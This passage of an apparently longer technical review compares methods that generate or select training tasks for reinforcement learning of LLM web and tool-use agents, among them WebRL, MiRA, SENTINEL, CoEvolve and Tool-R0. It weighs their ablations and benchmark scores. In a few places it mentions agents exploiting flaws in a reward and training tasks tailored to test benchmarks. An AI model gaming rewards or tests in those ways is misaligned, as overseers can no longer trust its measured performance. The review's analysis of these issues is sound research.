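| WebRL | 42.4% | 43.0% | 49.1% |

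(For the largest model, the abstract that Qi and colleagues published with the conference gives 47.3%.)

For Llama-3.1-8B, these percentages correspond to 8, 34, 50 and 70 of the 165 test tasks. Imitation alone accounts for 26 of the 62 tasks gained. WebRL's lead over DigiRL was largest on GitLab (46.7% against 26.7%) and smallest on the map (36.7% against 33.3%).

The overall gain seems reliable. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds, and WebRL finished above every baseline each time. They also tried three differently worded prompts for GPT-4o, which led to final scores of 42.4%, 40.6% and 43.6%.

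Qi and colleagues also broke the results down by task length. The imitation-trained agent's success rate fell noticeably as tasks got longer. DigiRL did better on medium-length tasks but struggled with those of more than ten steps. WebRL did much better than the other methods on long tasks, which Qi and colleagues credit to the curriculum.

The way task length was measured makes the comparison less convincing. A task's length is the number of steps in the shortest successful rollout by any of the agents. If only WebRL completes a task, its rollout alone sets the length, so detours can make a short task count as a long one that only WebRL completed. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent completed, so it cannot show how many long tasks remained out of reach. The remaining tasks, fewer than 165, are spread over ten length categories, which leaves few at each length.

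### How much did the new tasks contribute?

Qi and colleagues attribute WebRL's 12-point lead over DigiRL to its changing tasks, but the lead could also come from differences in how the two methods learn from their rollouts. DigiRL's update gives more weight to actions with a high advantage, but does not directly make bad actions less likely. WebRL's update directly makes bad actions less likely, and it also keeps the model close to the previous phase's model.

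In a cleaner test, Qi and colleagues changed only the tasks. They trained WebRL on the 500 first-phase instructions throughout and kept the update rule and the replay. This version ended between 32.7% and 34.5%, slightly above DigiRL and eight to ten points below the full method. Therefore, 12 to 14 of the 22 points that WebRL gained over imitation came without any new tasks after the first phase. The new tasks also helped under DigiRL's update rule. In an appendix experiment, DigiRL improved significantly when given the changing tasks, though it remained below WebRL.

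It is less clear why the new tasks helped. The fixed set also came from the method, since GPT-4o wrote it from the failures of the imitation-trained model. One run used a single batch of 500 such tasks eight times, while the full method used eight different batches, with 4,000 tasks in total. The full method could have done better because the later tasks matched the agent's current failures, or because there were more tasks. The critic's filter may also have contributed, since the critic was untrained when it chose the first batch. Qi and colleagues report no run with 4,000 tasks written in advance or from randomly chosen examples, which would separate these explanations.

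The paper also describes the tasks as becoming steadily more complex, but it supports this with examples rather than a measurement, and the prompt asks GPT-4o to keep the difficulty about the same. Difficulty could still rise indirectly. As the agent improves, it fails only harder tasks, so GPT-4o is given harder examples. The critic's scores should rise too, which would push easy tasks over the upper limit of 0.75 and bring some hard ones above the lower limit of 0.05.

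### A similar score without generated tasks

*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained a web agent without generating any tasks. It used the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set. These tasks come with grading rules, so no trained judge was needed. The algorithm is a version of GRPO for tasks with many turns. It always trains on fresh rollouts from the current model and needs no store of past successes.

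The same kind of imitation stage again took Llama-3.1-8B to 20.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 44.8%. WebRL had reached 42.4% with the same model and test tasks, but the difference is four tasks, too few to rank the methods. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, a statistical study, warns that results often depend on random seeds and on the settings for generating text.

A fixed set of tasks can therefore be enough to reach WebRL's level on this benchmark. WebRL's new tasks may still have helped, because Wei and colleagues changed several other things. Their rewards came from rules instead of a fallible judge, their update rule was different, and they prompted the agent to think before acting. That prompt alone raised the untrained Llama model's score from 4.8% to 8.5%. Their training tasks also come from the same collection as the test tasks, so they may resemble the test tasks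 more closely than GPT-4o's tasks do. The comparison also doesn't match the number of rollouts. A more useful comparison would add generated tasks to their method and change nothing else.

Their set-up can make training unstable, according to *WEBSERV* (2025), because several agents use one web server at the same time and can interfere with each other.

Wei and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B with and without imitation. Imitation raised its score from 6.1% to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.9%. Without imitation, reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse than its initial 6.1%. The model often produced incomplete commands, for example by leaving out a required argument, so it rarely earned a reward. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents on live websites, also begins with imitation, because small general-purpose models often know too little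 about using websites.

 The demonstrations in *OpenWebRL* come from a stronger open model.

In all these systems, the first successes come from demonstrations. WebRL's generated tasks improve an agent that already completes about a fifth of the test tasks. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested whether easier generated tasks could replace the imitation stage.

### Drawing on a pool of prepared tasks

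*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes MiRA, a method that combines a failure-driven curriculum with rewards for partial progress.

In MiRA, Gemini-2.5-Pro writes most of the tasks before training begins. Removing duplicates and infeasible tasks leaves a pool of 1,573. After each phase, a smaller Gemini model searches this pool for tasks that resemble the agent's recent failures, and up to 400 of these tasks go into the next phase. MiRA generates new tasks during training only for categories with few tasks in the pool, such as maps. It does this by altering the instructions of tasks the agent failed.

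Preparing the tasks in advance leaves time to check them. Wang, Gooding and colleagues removed tasks from the pool that were too similar in wording or function to any of the 165 test tasks. Qi and colleagues describe no such check for WebRL.

The disadvantage is that the pool runs out. Six phases of 400 tasks would need 2,400, so MiRA has to repeat some. In samples of 200 tasks per phase, the share that differed clearly from all earlier phases fell from 74% in the first phase to 8% in the sixth. The number of new kinds of error the agent revealed fell from 31 to 2.

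### Rewards for subgoals

MiRA's second component rewards progress within tasks without changing the tasks themselves. Wang, Gooding and colleagues found that, in the models they examined before reinforcement learning, 42% to 49% of failures came from agents getting stuck midway and repeating actions that led nowhere.

Gemini-2.5-Pro therefore divides each task into subgoals, usually four. If the task is to find the grand total of an invoice, the agent should open the invoices section, search for the invoice number, open the invoice and read the total. A second network, the potential critic, learns from successful rollouts to estimate progress P on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for each step is then

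r′ = r + α [P(next) − P(now)]

where r is the usual terminal reward and α is 0.3. Without discounting, the changes in P add up to the difference between the end and the start. An agent that gets halfway and then fails earns 0.15 in total, while one that makes no progress earns nothing. Two failed rollouts can now get different scores.

Completing the subgoals is an imperfect sign of completing the task. The agent completed the task in 79% of the rollouts where it completed every subgoal, and 40% of its successful rollouts missed at least one subgoal. A large α can therefore reward the wrong behaviour. In a shorter experiment, the success rate was 30.9% with α at 0, 36.4% at 0.3 and 25.5% at 0.8. A classical form of this reward is proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but Wang, Gooding and colleagues state that the proof does not cover their version.

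### Separating the curriculum from the subgoals

Wang, Gooding and colleagues trained Gemma3-12B with each method, using the same imitation-trained starting model and six phases.

| Training of Gemma3-12B | WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | All of WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | not reported |
| Imitation | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| DigiRL | 33.3% | not reported |
| WebRL | 35.1% | 24.0% |
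| MiRA without subgoal rewards | about 35% | not reported |
| MiRA | 43.0% | 30.4% |

MiRA scores 36.6 points higher than the untrained model. Imitation adds 24.5 of those points, reinforcement learning with the failure-driven curriculum adds about four, and subgoal rewards add about eight more. Some of the four points would probably have come from reinforcement learning on fixed tasks. No run combines subgoal rewards with fixed tasks, so the curriculum's own share is unknown. The curriculum could contribute more in the full method if subgoal rewards help the agent learn from tasks it would otherwise fail without any learning signal.

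MiRA without subgoal rewards does about as well as WebRL, and the two use similar update rules. Choosing prepared tasks by their similarity to failures may therefore work about as well as writing new ones in every phase.

WebRL's lead over DigiRL is also smaller here, at 1.8 points, or three test tasks, compared with 12.1 points in the original experiment. This experiment uses a different model, which performs much better after imitation, and trains it for six phases instead of eight. Any of these differences could explain the smaller lead, but the original gap does not seem to carry over to every model and set-up.

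The eight points for subgoal rewards also need a qualification, because the potential critic learned from other agents' successful rollouts before the main training, including those of an agent already trained with WebRL. The WebRL baseline had no comparable help.

### Why WebRL appears at 38.8%

Wang, Gooding and colleagues also compare MiRA's 43.0% with 38.8% for WebRL, although Qi and colleagues reported 42.4% for WebRL. The lower figure comes from retesting the released Llama-3.1-8B agent in a different set-up, without retraining it. Three tests gave 37.6%, 38.8% and 40.0%. Repeating only the trained judge's labelling changed the overall rate by another one or two points.

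Neither WebRL figure is directly comparable to MiRA's 43.0%, which comes from a larger model of a different family. On Llama-3.1-8B, MiRA reached 41.2%, which is 2.4 points above the retested WebRL agent and slightly below WebRL's original score. The standard errors are 1.2 and 1.1 points, so the 2.4-point lead could be chance. The comparison on Gemma3-12B, where MiRA leads by 7.9 points, is better evidence because both methods had the same starting model and number of phases. MiRA's lead on all 812 tasks is similar, at 6.4 points, but Wang, Gooding and colleagues describe checking the training pool for overlap only with the smaller set of 165.

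### What MiRA does for tasks the agent cannot start

MiRA still had an advantage when the agents got eight attempts at each task, with a pass@8 7.5 points higher than the baseline's after six phases. This suggests that MiRA made the agent more consistent and also helped it solve some additional tasks within eight attempts.

The share of rollouts that got stuck midway fell from about 33% after imitation to about 21% after MiRA, but the agent more often stopped with a wrong answer, which happened in about 31% of cases. Wang, Gooding and colleagues suggest that training rewards successful endings so strongly that agents learn to finish even when they are unsure.

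Wang, Gooding and colleagues note that the subgoal rewards give no signal if the agent never reaches the first subgoal, which leaves only the terminal reward. For such a task, MiRA has to rely on its curriculum, and the pool may contain no similar task that the agent can do.

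## How can task generation respond to mastered, partly solved and never-solved tasks?

MiRA searches a pool for tasks that resemble the agent's failures, whereas SENTINEL, the method of Wang, Lu and colleagues, writes new tasks. It writes harder versions of tasks the agent has mastered, new tasks based on the mistakes the agent makes on tasks it sometimes solves, and easier versions of tasks the agent has never solved.

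The agents handle customer service for a bank, a shop and an airline. The banking tasks are the hardest. According to Shi and colleagues, a banking task requires 18.6 of the bank's 698 documents on average. Fifty-one tools are mentioned only in the documents, so the agent has to find them there before it can use them. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the right documents, the best model completed only 39.7% of the tasks.

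### Four sources of new tasks

SENTINEL trains the agent with GRPO on groups of eight attempts. Between updates, a much larger language model, Kimi K3, analyzes the agent's results and writes new tasks based on them. Suppose a customer with a locked debit card asks the agent to unlock it. The records show that the bank locked the card because of suspected fraud, and the bank's rules require such a card to be replaced.

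Suppose first that the agent replaces the card in five attempts and unlocks it in the other three. The task is partly solved, so Kimi K3 receives a failed attempt along with failures from other tasks. It sorts them into at most six failure modes and describes each by the situation that triggers the mistake, such as "the customer asks for a particular remedy, but the records call for another". It then puts a new customer with different records into the same situation. Kimi K3 treats a task the same way if the agent seems to have forgotten it, meaning that all eight attempts fail although at least half succeeded in one of the previous four groups of attempts.

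SENTINEL classes the locked-card task as never solved if the agent fails all 16 attempts in two full groups. A task that the agent solves 10% of the time would also get this label 19% of the time. Kimi K3 first decides whether the agent or the task is at fault. If the task is at fault, for instance because the customer's story contradicts the records, Kimi K3 writes no variant. If the agent is at fault, Kimi K3 looks for the step where the agent goes wrong and writes a shorter task around that step. For example, the agent might use up its context searching the documents to handle several requests and never check why the card is locked. The easier task would then contain one request and few records, and the customer would mention the fraud warning without being asked.

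A task counts as mastered when all eight attempts succeed. Kimi K3 then plans a change that should make the agent fail sometimes. For example, the customer might have two similar cards, locked for different reasons, and specify which one they mean only if the agent asks. Or the customer might insist on unlocking the card after the agent explains the rule. The rules and tools stay fixed, so Kimi K3 can change only the customer and the records. As a result, harder tasks are often more misleading but not necessarily longer.

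The fourth source is exploration. Kimi K3 receives a count of how many training tasks have used each document and proposes situations from the parts of the rules that few tasks have covered. After many tasks about locked cards, it might propose one about referral bonuses. The agent has not yet failed in these situations, so Kimi K3 has to guess which mistake the new task should test.

All four paths build tasks in the same way. Kimi K3 quotes the relevant rules, then writes the customer's records, a script for the simulated customer and the correct actions. The script usually includes something that tempts the agent to make the mistake. In banking, the grader checks only the final database, so the mistake has to change something there. If the correct behaviour is only to explain a rule, Kimi K3 does not write the task. Once a task is written, a program executes the correct actions, and Kimi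 K3 reviews the task before it enters training.

*RLAnything* (2026) describes a method that acts on both mastered and never-solved tasks, although Wang, Lu and colleagues say that no method before their own work does so. It uses the agent's accuracy and errors on a task to make the task easier or harder. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it replaces an object the agent cannot find with one that is easier to find, and hides objects better when the task is too easy. SENTINEL differs mainly in that it writes new customers and records around a diagnosed mistake.

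### The ATM-fee task

Wang, Lu and colleagues follow one real task through training. A customer with three checking accounts asks the agent to check the ATM fees for November. The accounts contain nine errors, and the agent must refund the correct net amount to each account. At first it succeeds in one of eight attempts. Kimi K3 identifies that the agent finds most of the errors but misses one, a $15 fee on a $400 foreign withdrawal that should have been $12 at the 3% rate.

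In the new task, another customer points out an obvious error, a $3 fee charged twice, and asks the agent to check everything else. The task is designed to tempt the agent into fixing only that error. To pass, the agent must also notice that the bank charged a $20 fee on a $600 foreign withdrawal, when the 3% fee should have been $18.

The agent passed the new task in five to seven of eight attempts per group before mastering it at training step 44. On the original task, it succeeded five times in the next group and four in the one after, up from one. Kimi K3 then found that the agent was also miscounting the free withdrawals on one account, and wrote a chain of three tasks about this mistake. By step 42, the agent was passing the original task in only two of eight attempts.

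The new task clearly gave the agent something to learn from, but it is less clear that this helped with the original task. Although the agent improved on the original task soon after the new one entered training, it was also training on other tasks, and most of the gain later disappeared.

### Dividing the work between the paths

SENTINEL builds about four tasks per round in banking, and each path gets a share that depends on its past hit rate. A hit is a new task on which the agent gets mixed results, and a miss is one that turns out to be too easy or too hard. With h recent hits and m recent misses, a path's hit rate is

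hit rate = (h + a) / (h + m + 2a)

The constant a acts like a additional hits and a additional misses for every path, so that one or two early results cannot decide a path's future. SENTINEL gives out most of the work in proportion to the hit rates and divides a small part w equally among the four paths:

share = (1 − w) × hit rate / (sum of the four hit rates) + w/4

Here is one round with invented counts, a = 2 and w = 0.1.

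| Path | Hits | Misses | Hit rate | Share of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly solved tasks | 16 | 4 | 18/24 = 0.75 | 36.25% |
| Mastered tasks | 4 | 4 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 25% |
| Never-solved tasks | 1 | 7 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 13.75% |
| Exploration | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 25% |

The hit rates add up to 2, so the first path gets 0.9 × 0.75/2 + 0.025, or 36.25%. The equal part guarantees every path at least 2.5%. Exploration starts at 0.50 because it has no results yet, but a separate cap limits it to one task every third round, regardless of its share.

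By round 29 of the banking run, the path for partly solved tasks had 27 hits in its last 30 results, giving it a hit rate of 29/34, or 85%. It received 43 of the 78 jobs in rounds 10 to 29. Exploration had the second-highest hit rate, at 67%, but this was based on only five results.

The rule rewards a path for producing mixed groups, whether or not those groups improve the agent on the target tasks. It also uses the never-solved path less when the agent still fails the easier variants. The agent may most need another intermediate step in those cases, but each task can have only one easier variant, and a chain of variants can have at most four steps.

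SENTINEL uses a second rule to choose which tasks the agent practises. Generated tasks replace some of the original ones in each batch, up to a maximum share of 0.5 + 0.5(p₀ − 0.5), where p₀ is the agent's early success rate on the original tasks. They can make up half of the groups at a success rate of 50% and 65% at a success rate of 80%, because a strong agent has less to learn from the original tasks. SENTINEL chooses among the generated tasks using the p(1 − p) score of Foster and colleagues, with the success rate estimated from the last two groups. It drops tasks that the agent has mastered and retries never-solved ones at most twice, ten steps apart, in case the agent can now solve them.

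### Test results

Wang, Lu and colleagues held out 40 test tasks each for banking and retail and 20 for the airline. They compared SENTINEL with GRPO trained only on the original training tasks. Both methods used the same rewards, including partial credit of up to 0.3 for failed attempts.

| Test setting | GRPO | SENTINEL | Additional successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 27B model | 55.8% | 60.8% | 6 in 120 attempts |
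| Banking, 9B model | 45.0% | 47.5% | 3 in 120 attempts |
| Retail | 85.0% | 88.3% | 4 in 120 attempts |
| Airline | 76.2% | 81.2% | 4 in 80 attempts |

SENTINEL scores higher than GRPO in all four settings, but no single lead is large enough to be convincing. If the attempts were independent, each banking score for the larger model would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two methods. Over all four settings, SENTINEL succeeded in 301 of 440 attempts and GRPO in 284, a difference of 3.9 points with a standard error of about 3. These calculations don't include variation between training runs. Each score also comes from the best checkpoint of its run, and picking the best of several noisy scores tends to inflate both methods' results.

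Before reinforcement learning, the agents learned by imitating successful rollouts: 792 for banking, 2,872 for retail and 1,482 for the airline. The results therefore show what SENTINEL adds to an agent that already completes many of the tasks.

The banking scores also cannot be compared directly with public ones. GPT-5.5 led the benchmark's leaderboard at 37.4% in an update from Sierra, the company that maintains it. That score covers all 97 tasks, whereas Wang, Lu and colleagues first corrected several faulty tasks and tools, then tested on 40 tasks.

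An earlier version of SENTINEL, which only grouped failures and wrote tasks about them, had a larger lead on retail tasks. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 66.4% to 74.9%, while GRPO on general synthetic tasks reached 69.0%. When the model had first imitated worked examples, it started at 74.3%. Training on general tasks lowered that score to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that the general tasks may have led the model to repeat tool calls or exploit flaws in the reward. The lead in the newer experiment may be smaller partly because its baseline is much stronger.

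### Which parts matter?

Wang, Lu and colleagues tested several reduced versions of SENTINEL on the banking tasks with the larger model.

| Training tasks | Test pass rate | Successes in 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks only (GRPO) | 55.8% | 67 |
| SENTINEL without diagnosis | 55.8% | 67 |
| Tasks generated once, before training | 56.7% | 68 |
| Tasks reused from an earlier run | 56.7% | 68 |
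| 100 offline tasks | 57.5% | 69 |
| 486 offline tasks | 58.3% | 70 |
| Partly-solved path alone | 60.0% | 72 |
| Full SENTINEL | 60.8% | 73 |

Without diagnosis, the new tasks did not improve on plain GRPO. The offline tasks came from customer goals that Wang, Lu and colleagues wrote from the bank's documents, without reference to the agent's failures. Nearly five times as many offline tasks led to only one more success, so the quantity of tasks does not seem to explain SENTINEL's lead.

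The reused tasks are the most informative comparison. The same kind of process had generated them in an earlier run, so they were not tailored to the new agent's mistakes. Training on them yielded only one more success than GRPO. This supports the idea that tasks work best when they match the current agent's mistakes, an effect that the WebRL experiments could not separate from that of having more tasks. The support is tentative because the best and worst results differ by six successes.

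The part of SENTINEL that has shown a benefit is its path for partly solved tasks, which the agent can already complete some of the time. Used alone, this path came within one success of the full method. On this evidence, harder variants, easier variants and exploration together added almost nothing to the test score. They may matter more in longer training, as partly solved tasks run out. New failure modes were already becoming rarer. Kimi K3 found 26 by round 10, 15 more by round 20 and six more by round 26.

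Diagnosis can also help without new tasks. In *SEAL*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of 400 function-calling tasks from BFCL. Fixed rules classified the errors in each attempt, such as failing to call a tool when the task required one. Their system then gave the agent general hints about its recurring errors during later training and changed how much each attempt counted in the GRPO update. On 400 other tasks, without the hints, the model scored 40.25%, compared with 30.75% after ordinary GRPO with the same number of rollouts. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap is 38 tasks. SENTINEL's ablations never use its diagnosis without new tasks, so they cannot show how much that simpler approach would have achieved.

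### Dependence on Kimi K3

In SENTINEL, the agent attempts the training tasks and Kimi K3 does almost everything else. It finds the failure modes, writes and reviews the tasks, and in banking also supplied the successful rollouts that the agent first imitated. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It is about 100 times the size of the largest agent in these experiments and 700 times the size of the smallest.

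The trained agent scored higher than Kimi K3 on the test tasks in three of the four settings. Imitation alone would not normally achieve this, which suggests that the agent is not simply copying a stronger model. However, the comparison favours the agent, because it trained on these particular services and Kimi K3 did not.

Writing a task is also easier than solving it. Kimi K3 chooses the rules and the correct outcome before it writes the customer's request, whereas the agent has to work out both from the conversation and the documents. Kimi K3 succeeded on 28% to 70% of its first attempts at banking tasks it had written itself, depending on the type of task. A model can therefore write useful tasks that it often fails. None of the ablations replaces Kimi K3 with a smaller model, so they do not show how capable the model that writes the tasks has to be.

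### Finding tasks by exploring again

SENTINEL's writer starts from a failure mode and constructs a situation to test it. *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for new tasks in the environment. It uses the agent's results to send another language model back into the environment to explore, and that model turns what it finds into tasks.

The starting set contains 100 tasks that the exploring model, Qwen3-Max, found without guidance. The agent trains on them with GRPO, and every ten steps CoEvolve looks for three signals in its rollouts:

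- A forgetting signal means that the agent fails a task on which it recently succeeded.
- A boundary signal means that a group is mixed.
- A rare signal marks a pattern of actions that makes up less than a set share of those seen so far, for example 5%.

Qwen3-Max reads each marked rollout, summarises what went wrong or was unstable, and explores the environment several times guided by that summary. It then writes a task and a solution based on what it saw. CoEvolve keeps the task if running the solution completes it or earns some reward.

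In one such task, the agent has to like every song in a Spotify queue that the user has not already liked, which requires fetching two lists, comparing them and acting on the difference. In an original task from the same environment, the agent only has to find out how many people follow the artist of the current song. On BFCL, the new tasks also tended to need more turns than the original ones, so this curriculum lengthens some training tasks.

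The forgetting signal is noisier than SENTINEL's. A single failed rollout after a recent success triggers it, which will happen often on a task with a steady 50% success rate. SENTINEL's requires all eight attempts in a group to fail, which would happen by chance in only about one in 256 groups on the same task.

CoEvolve has no signal specifically for tasks the agent has never solved. Its forgetting signal requires an earlier success and its boundary signal requires a current one, so a never-solved task triggers a signal only if the agent does something rare while failing it. In this respect, CoEvolve resembles SENTINEL's path for partly solved tasks, which produced nearly all of SENTINEL's gain.

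### How much does the feedback add?

Yang, Ma and colleagues tested CoEvolve on BFCL and on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps for music, email and other services. They report average gains of 15.6 to 19.4 points over untrained models. The GRPO columns show how much of those gains came from ordinary training on a fixed set of synthetic tasks.

| Model | AppWorld: untrained | GRPO | CoEvolve | BFCL: untrained | GRPO | CoEvolve |
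|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 26.8% | 28.0% | 13.5% | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 28.6% | 35.7% | 26.5% | 58.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 43.5% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

CoEvolve beat GRPO in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 7.1 points. The additional exploration took about 10% of training time on AppWorld and 13% on BFCL. With Qwen3-4B, CoEvolve also beat GRPO by about five points on both ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

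An ablation with Qwen3-4B separates the effect of adding new tasks from the effect of basing them on the agent's results. Adding tasks from random exploration raised the AppWorld score from 28.6% to 30.4%, and using the feedback signals raised it to 35.7%. The same two steps raised the BFCL score from 58.0% to 60.5% and then to 63.0%. Feedback therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain on AppWorld and half of the gain on BFCL.

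Each signal seems to contribute. Removing the forgetting signal hurt most, lowering the AppWorld score to 30.4%, while removing either of the others left it between 33% and 34%. Removing the check on new tasks lowered the score even further, to 27.4%, slightly worse than GRPO with no new tasks.

Yang, Ma and colleagues also varied the exploring model, but Wang, Lu and colleagues did not in their ablations. Each pair of BFCL scores uses the same model for the initial tasks and for later exploration.

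| Exploring model | Initial tasks only | With CoEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 54.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen-Max | 58.0% | 63.0% |

The feedback helped even when the explorer was no larger than the agent. But a fixed set of tasks from the strongest explorer did better than the full method with the weakest one, so the quality of the explorer can matter more than whether the tasks adapt.

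The agents differed on more tasks than their overall scores suggest. On AppWorld, the CoEvolve agent solved 28 test tasks (16.7%) that the GRPO agent failed, but failed 16 (9.5%) that the GRPO agent solved, for a net gain of seven points. On more than half of the AppWorld test tasks, both agents failed. On BFCL, the CoEvolve agent gained 10% of the tasks and lost 5%. Some of these differences would appear between any two training runs.

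*EvoMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to imitation. After each round, the system analyses the agent's failures, adapts tasks that have passed its checks, and has a stronger model demonstrate solutions for the agent to copy. Three rounds raised a 27-billion-parameter model's scores on three tool-use benchmarks by 16.5, 10.2 and 12.6 points. However, the failures that guide the new tasks come from the same benchmark tasks that later measure the improvement. The system can therefore tailor its training tasks to the test, so the gains may overstate how much the agent would improve on tasks that did not guide its training.

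## Can an agent write its own training tasks without human examples?

In SENTINEL and most runs of CoEvolve, a stronger model writes the new tasks. Self-play tries to do without a stronger model by using two copies of the same starting model, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that trains on them. In principle, the two could keep improving each other without human examples. So far, self-play has produced large gains on short tasks, but these gains often level off after a few rounds.

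### The proposer's reward

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) use self-play to teach small models to call software tools. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct tool call. The solver receives the request and the tools, and attempts the call eight times. If p̂ is the share of attempts that match the proposer's answer, the proposer's reward for difficulty is

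- 0 if no attempt matches;
- exp(−(p̂ − 0.25)² / (2 × 0.12²)) if at least one attempt matches but p̂ is below 0.25;
- 1 if p̂ is between 0.25 and 0.75;
- exp(−(p̂ − 0.75)² / (2 × 0.12²)) if p̂ is above 0.75.

The proposer earns nothing for a task the solver never completes and 1 for a task the solver completes half the time. The proposer earns exp(−0.0625/0.0288), or about 0.11, for a task the solver always completes, and about 0.58 when one or seven of eight attempts match.

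Acikgoz and colleagues give no reward for a task if all eight attempts at it fail, because such a task is likely to be ambiguous or impossible. But the rule also discourages tasks that are merely very hard, since these will often go unsolved too.

The proposer earns further rewards for correct formatting, for answers that use the listed tools properly, and for requests that the solver rates as coherent. Once trained, it writes 10,000 tasks. A filter removes duplicates and tasks on which the solver's answers do not consistently match the proposer's. The solver then trains on 2,000 of the remaining tasks, from easy to hard, and the next round begins.

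*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler formula, 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|, which peaks at 1 when p̂ is 0.5 and falls to 0 when p̂ is 0 or 1. However, its proposer supplies no answer, so p̂ is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. The proposer can therefore earn the full reward for a problem the solver always gets wrong, if exactly five of the ten wrong answers are the same.

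### Who writes the tasks?

Two other systems depart further from pure self-play by using a separate model to write the tasks. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) calls its method self-questioning, but Qwen-Plus explores the environment and writes the tasks. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second 7-billion-parameter model to write tasks matched to the agent's ability. The paper calls this model an environment simulator, but it writes whole tasks and does not predict how an environment would respond to each action.

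| System | Task writer | What the writer sees | How difficulty is set | Where the solver acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent0 | Trained copy of the solver's base model | No existing tasks | Agreement among ten answers, with a bonus for tool use | Python interpreter |
| Tool-R0 | Trained copy of the solver's base model | A topic, a type of context, and the number of tools and calls | Matches with the writer's answer in eight attempts | No environment; it only writes the calls |
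| AgentEvolver | Qwen-Plus, without training | A description of the environment, user preferences and the results of exploration | A chosen number of objects, attributes and operations | The benchmark environments |
| GenEnv | Trained 7B simulator | A seed task and recent success rates | Success rate over a batch of task variations | Tasks from the simulator, with no live environment |

Humans still contribute to some of these systems. Zhai and colleagues prepared the environment descriptions and preferences, and Guo and colleagues started from an existing training set. Agent0 and Tool-R0 use no existing tasks, although users of Tool-R0 choose how often each topic comes up.

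GenEnv's reward is exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²), where p̂ is the agent's success rate across a batch of task variations and β sets how sharply the reward falls as p̂ moves away from 0.5. Because p̂ is measured over the whole batch, a batch can earn the full reward if the agent always completes half of the variations and never completes the others. No variation would then produce a mixed group of successes and failures.

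### Gains on short tasks

Agent0, Tool-R0 and GenEnv all report large improvements over the untrained model. The baselines below are R-Zero, an earlier self-play method for mathematics; the best of four existing tool-calling datasets; and ReSearch, a search agent.

| System | Model | Benchmarks | Untrained | Baseline | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent0 | Qwen3-8B | Seven mathematics sets | 49.2% | 54.7% | 58.2% |
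| Tool-R0 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Five tool-calling sets | 24.9% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| GenEnv | Qwen2.5-7B | Five mixed sets | 33.0% | 34.7% | 53.6% |

(Acikgoz and colleagues give 47.84% for Tool-R0, but the five scores they list average 47.3%.)

Agent0's solver can run Python code. Access to the interpreter alone raised the untrained model's score to 53.2%, so self-play added five of the nine points. R-Zero has no interpreter, which may explain part of Agent0's lead. The proposer learned to write harder problems. The first-round solver passed 64% of the tasks from round one but only 51% of those from round three. Even the later tasks took just 2.6 tool calls on average, so they were short reasoning problems.

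Tool-R0's tasks also became more complex. An early one had a one-sentence request and a single tool with two parameters. A task from the third round described a trip with five constraints, and the solver had to book a flight and then a hotel with a check-in date after the flight's arrival. This later task still requires only two calls, and the tests compare the calls with a reference answer without running them.

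Tool-R0's lead over the best existing dataset was narrow overall but varied widely between benchmarks. It was about ten points ahead on SealTool and eleven behind on API-Bank. Acikgoz and colleagues describe the comparison models as supervised fine-tuning baselines, so the lead may come from reinforcement learning as well as from the choice of tasks.

Results differ on how much the proposer needs to learn. Tool-R0 still reached 41.7% with an untrained proposer, keeping about three-quarters of its gain. Agent0 with an untrained proposer scored 46.8% in mathematics, lower than the model before any training. Tool-R0 did much worse, at 30.4%, when the proposer and solver shared one set of weights. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that the updates for writing tasks interfered with those for solving them.

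GenEnv's biggest gains were on ALFWorld, from 14.2% to 54.5%, and on BFCL, from 7.0% to 41.8%. Both benchmarks contain long tasks, but Guo and colleagues split ALFWorld into single steps and BFCL into single turns. If a task required ten correct steps, each with a 54.5% chance, an agent would succeed about 0.2% of the time, though in practice a task can still succeed after a step that differs from the expected one. On TravelPlanner, which scores complete plans, GenEnv raised the score only from 14.3% to 16.6%.

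Matching tasks to the agent's level seemed to help. On BFCL validation tasks, GenEnv scored 12.3% higher than a version with an untrained simulator. It also scored slightly higher (0.458 against 0.438) than a version that used 3.3 times as much synthetic data from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Gains on long tasks

Of the four systems, only AgentEvolver was tested on complete long tasks. Zhai and colleagues used AppWorld and the multi-turn part of BFCL, with up to 30 steps per rollout.

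Before training, Qwen-Plus tries out actions in the environment. It explores broadly at first, then follows promising paths further while looking only at recent observations, which discourages it from settling into one pattern. A language model then turns the record of this exploration into tasks, each with a reference solution. The system discards any task whose solution fails when replayed. During training, another model judges the agent's rollouts against the reference solution. The Self-Challenging Agent, a related system, instead writes an executable check for each task.

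Zhai and colleagues compared these tasks with the benchmarks' original training tasks. The figures are average success rates over eight attempts.

| Training tasks | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
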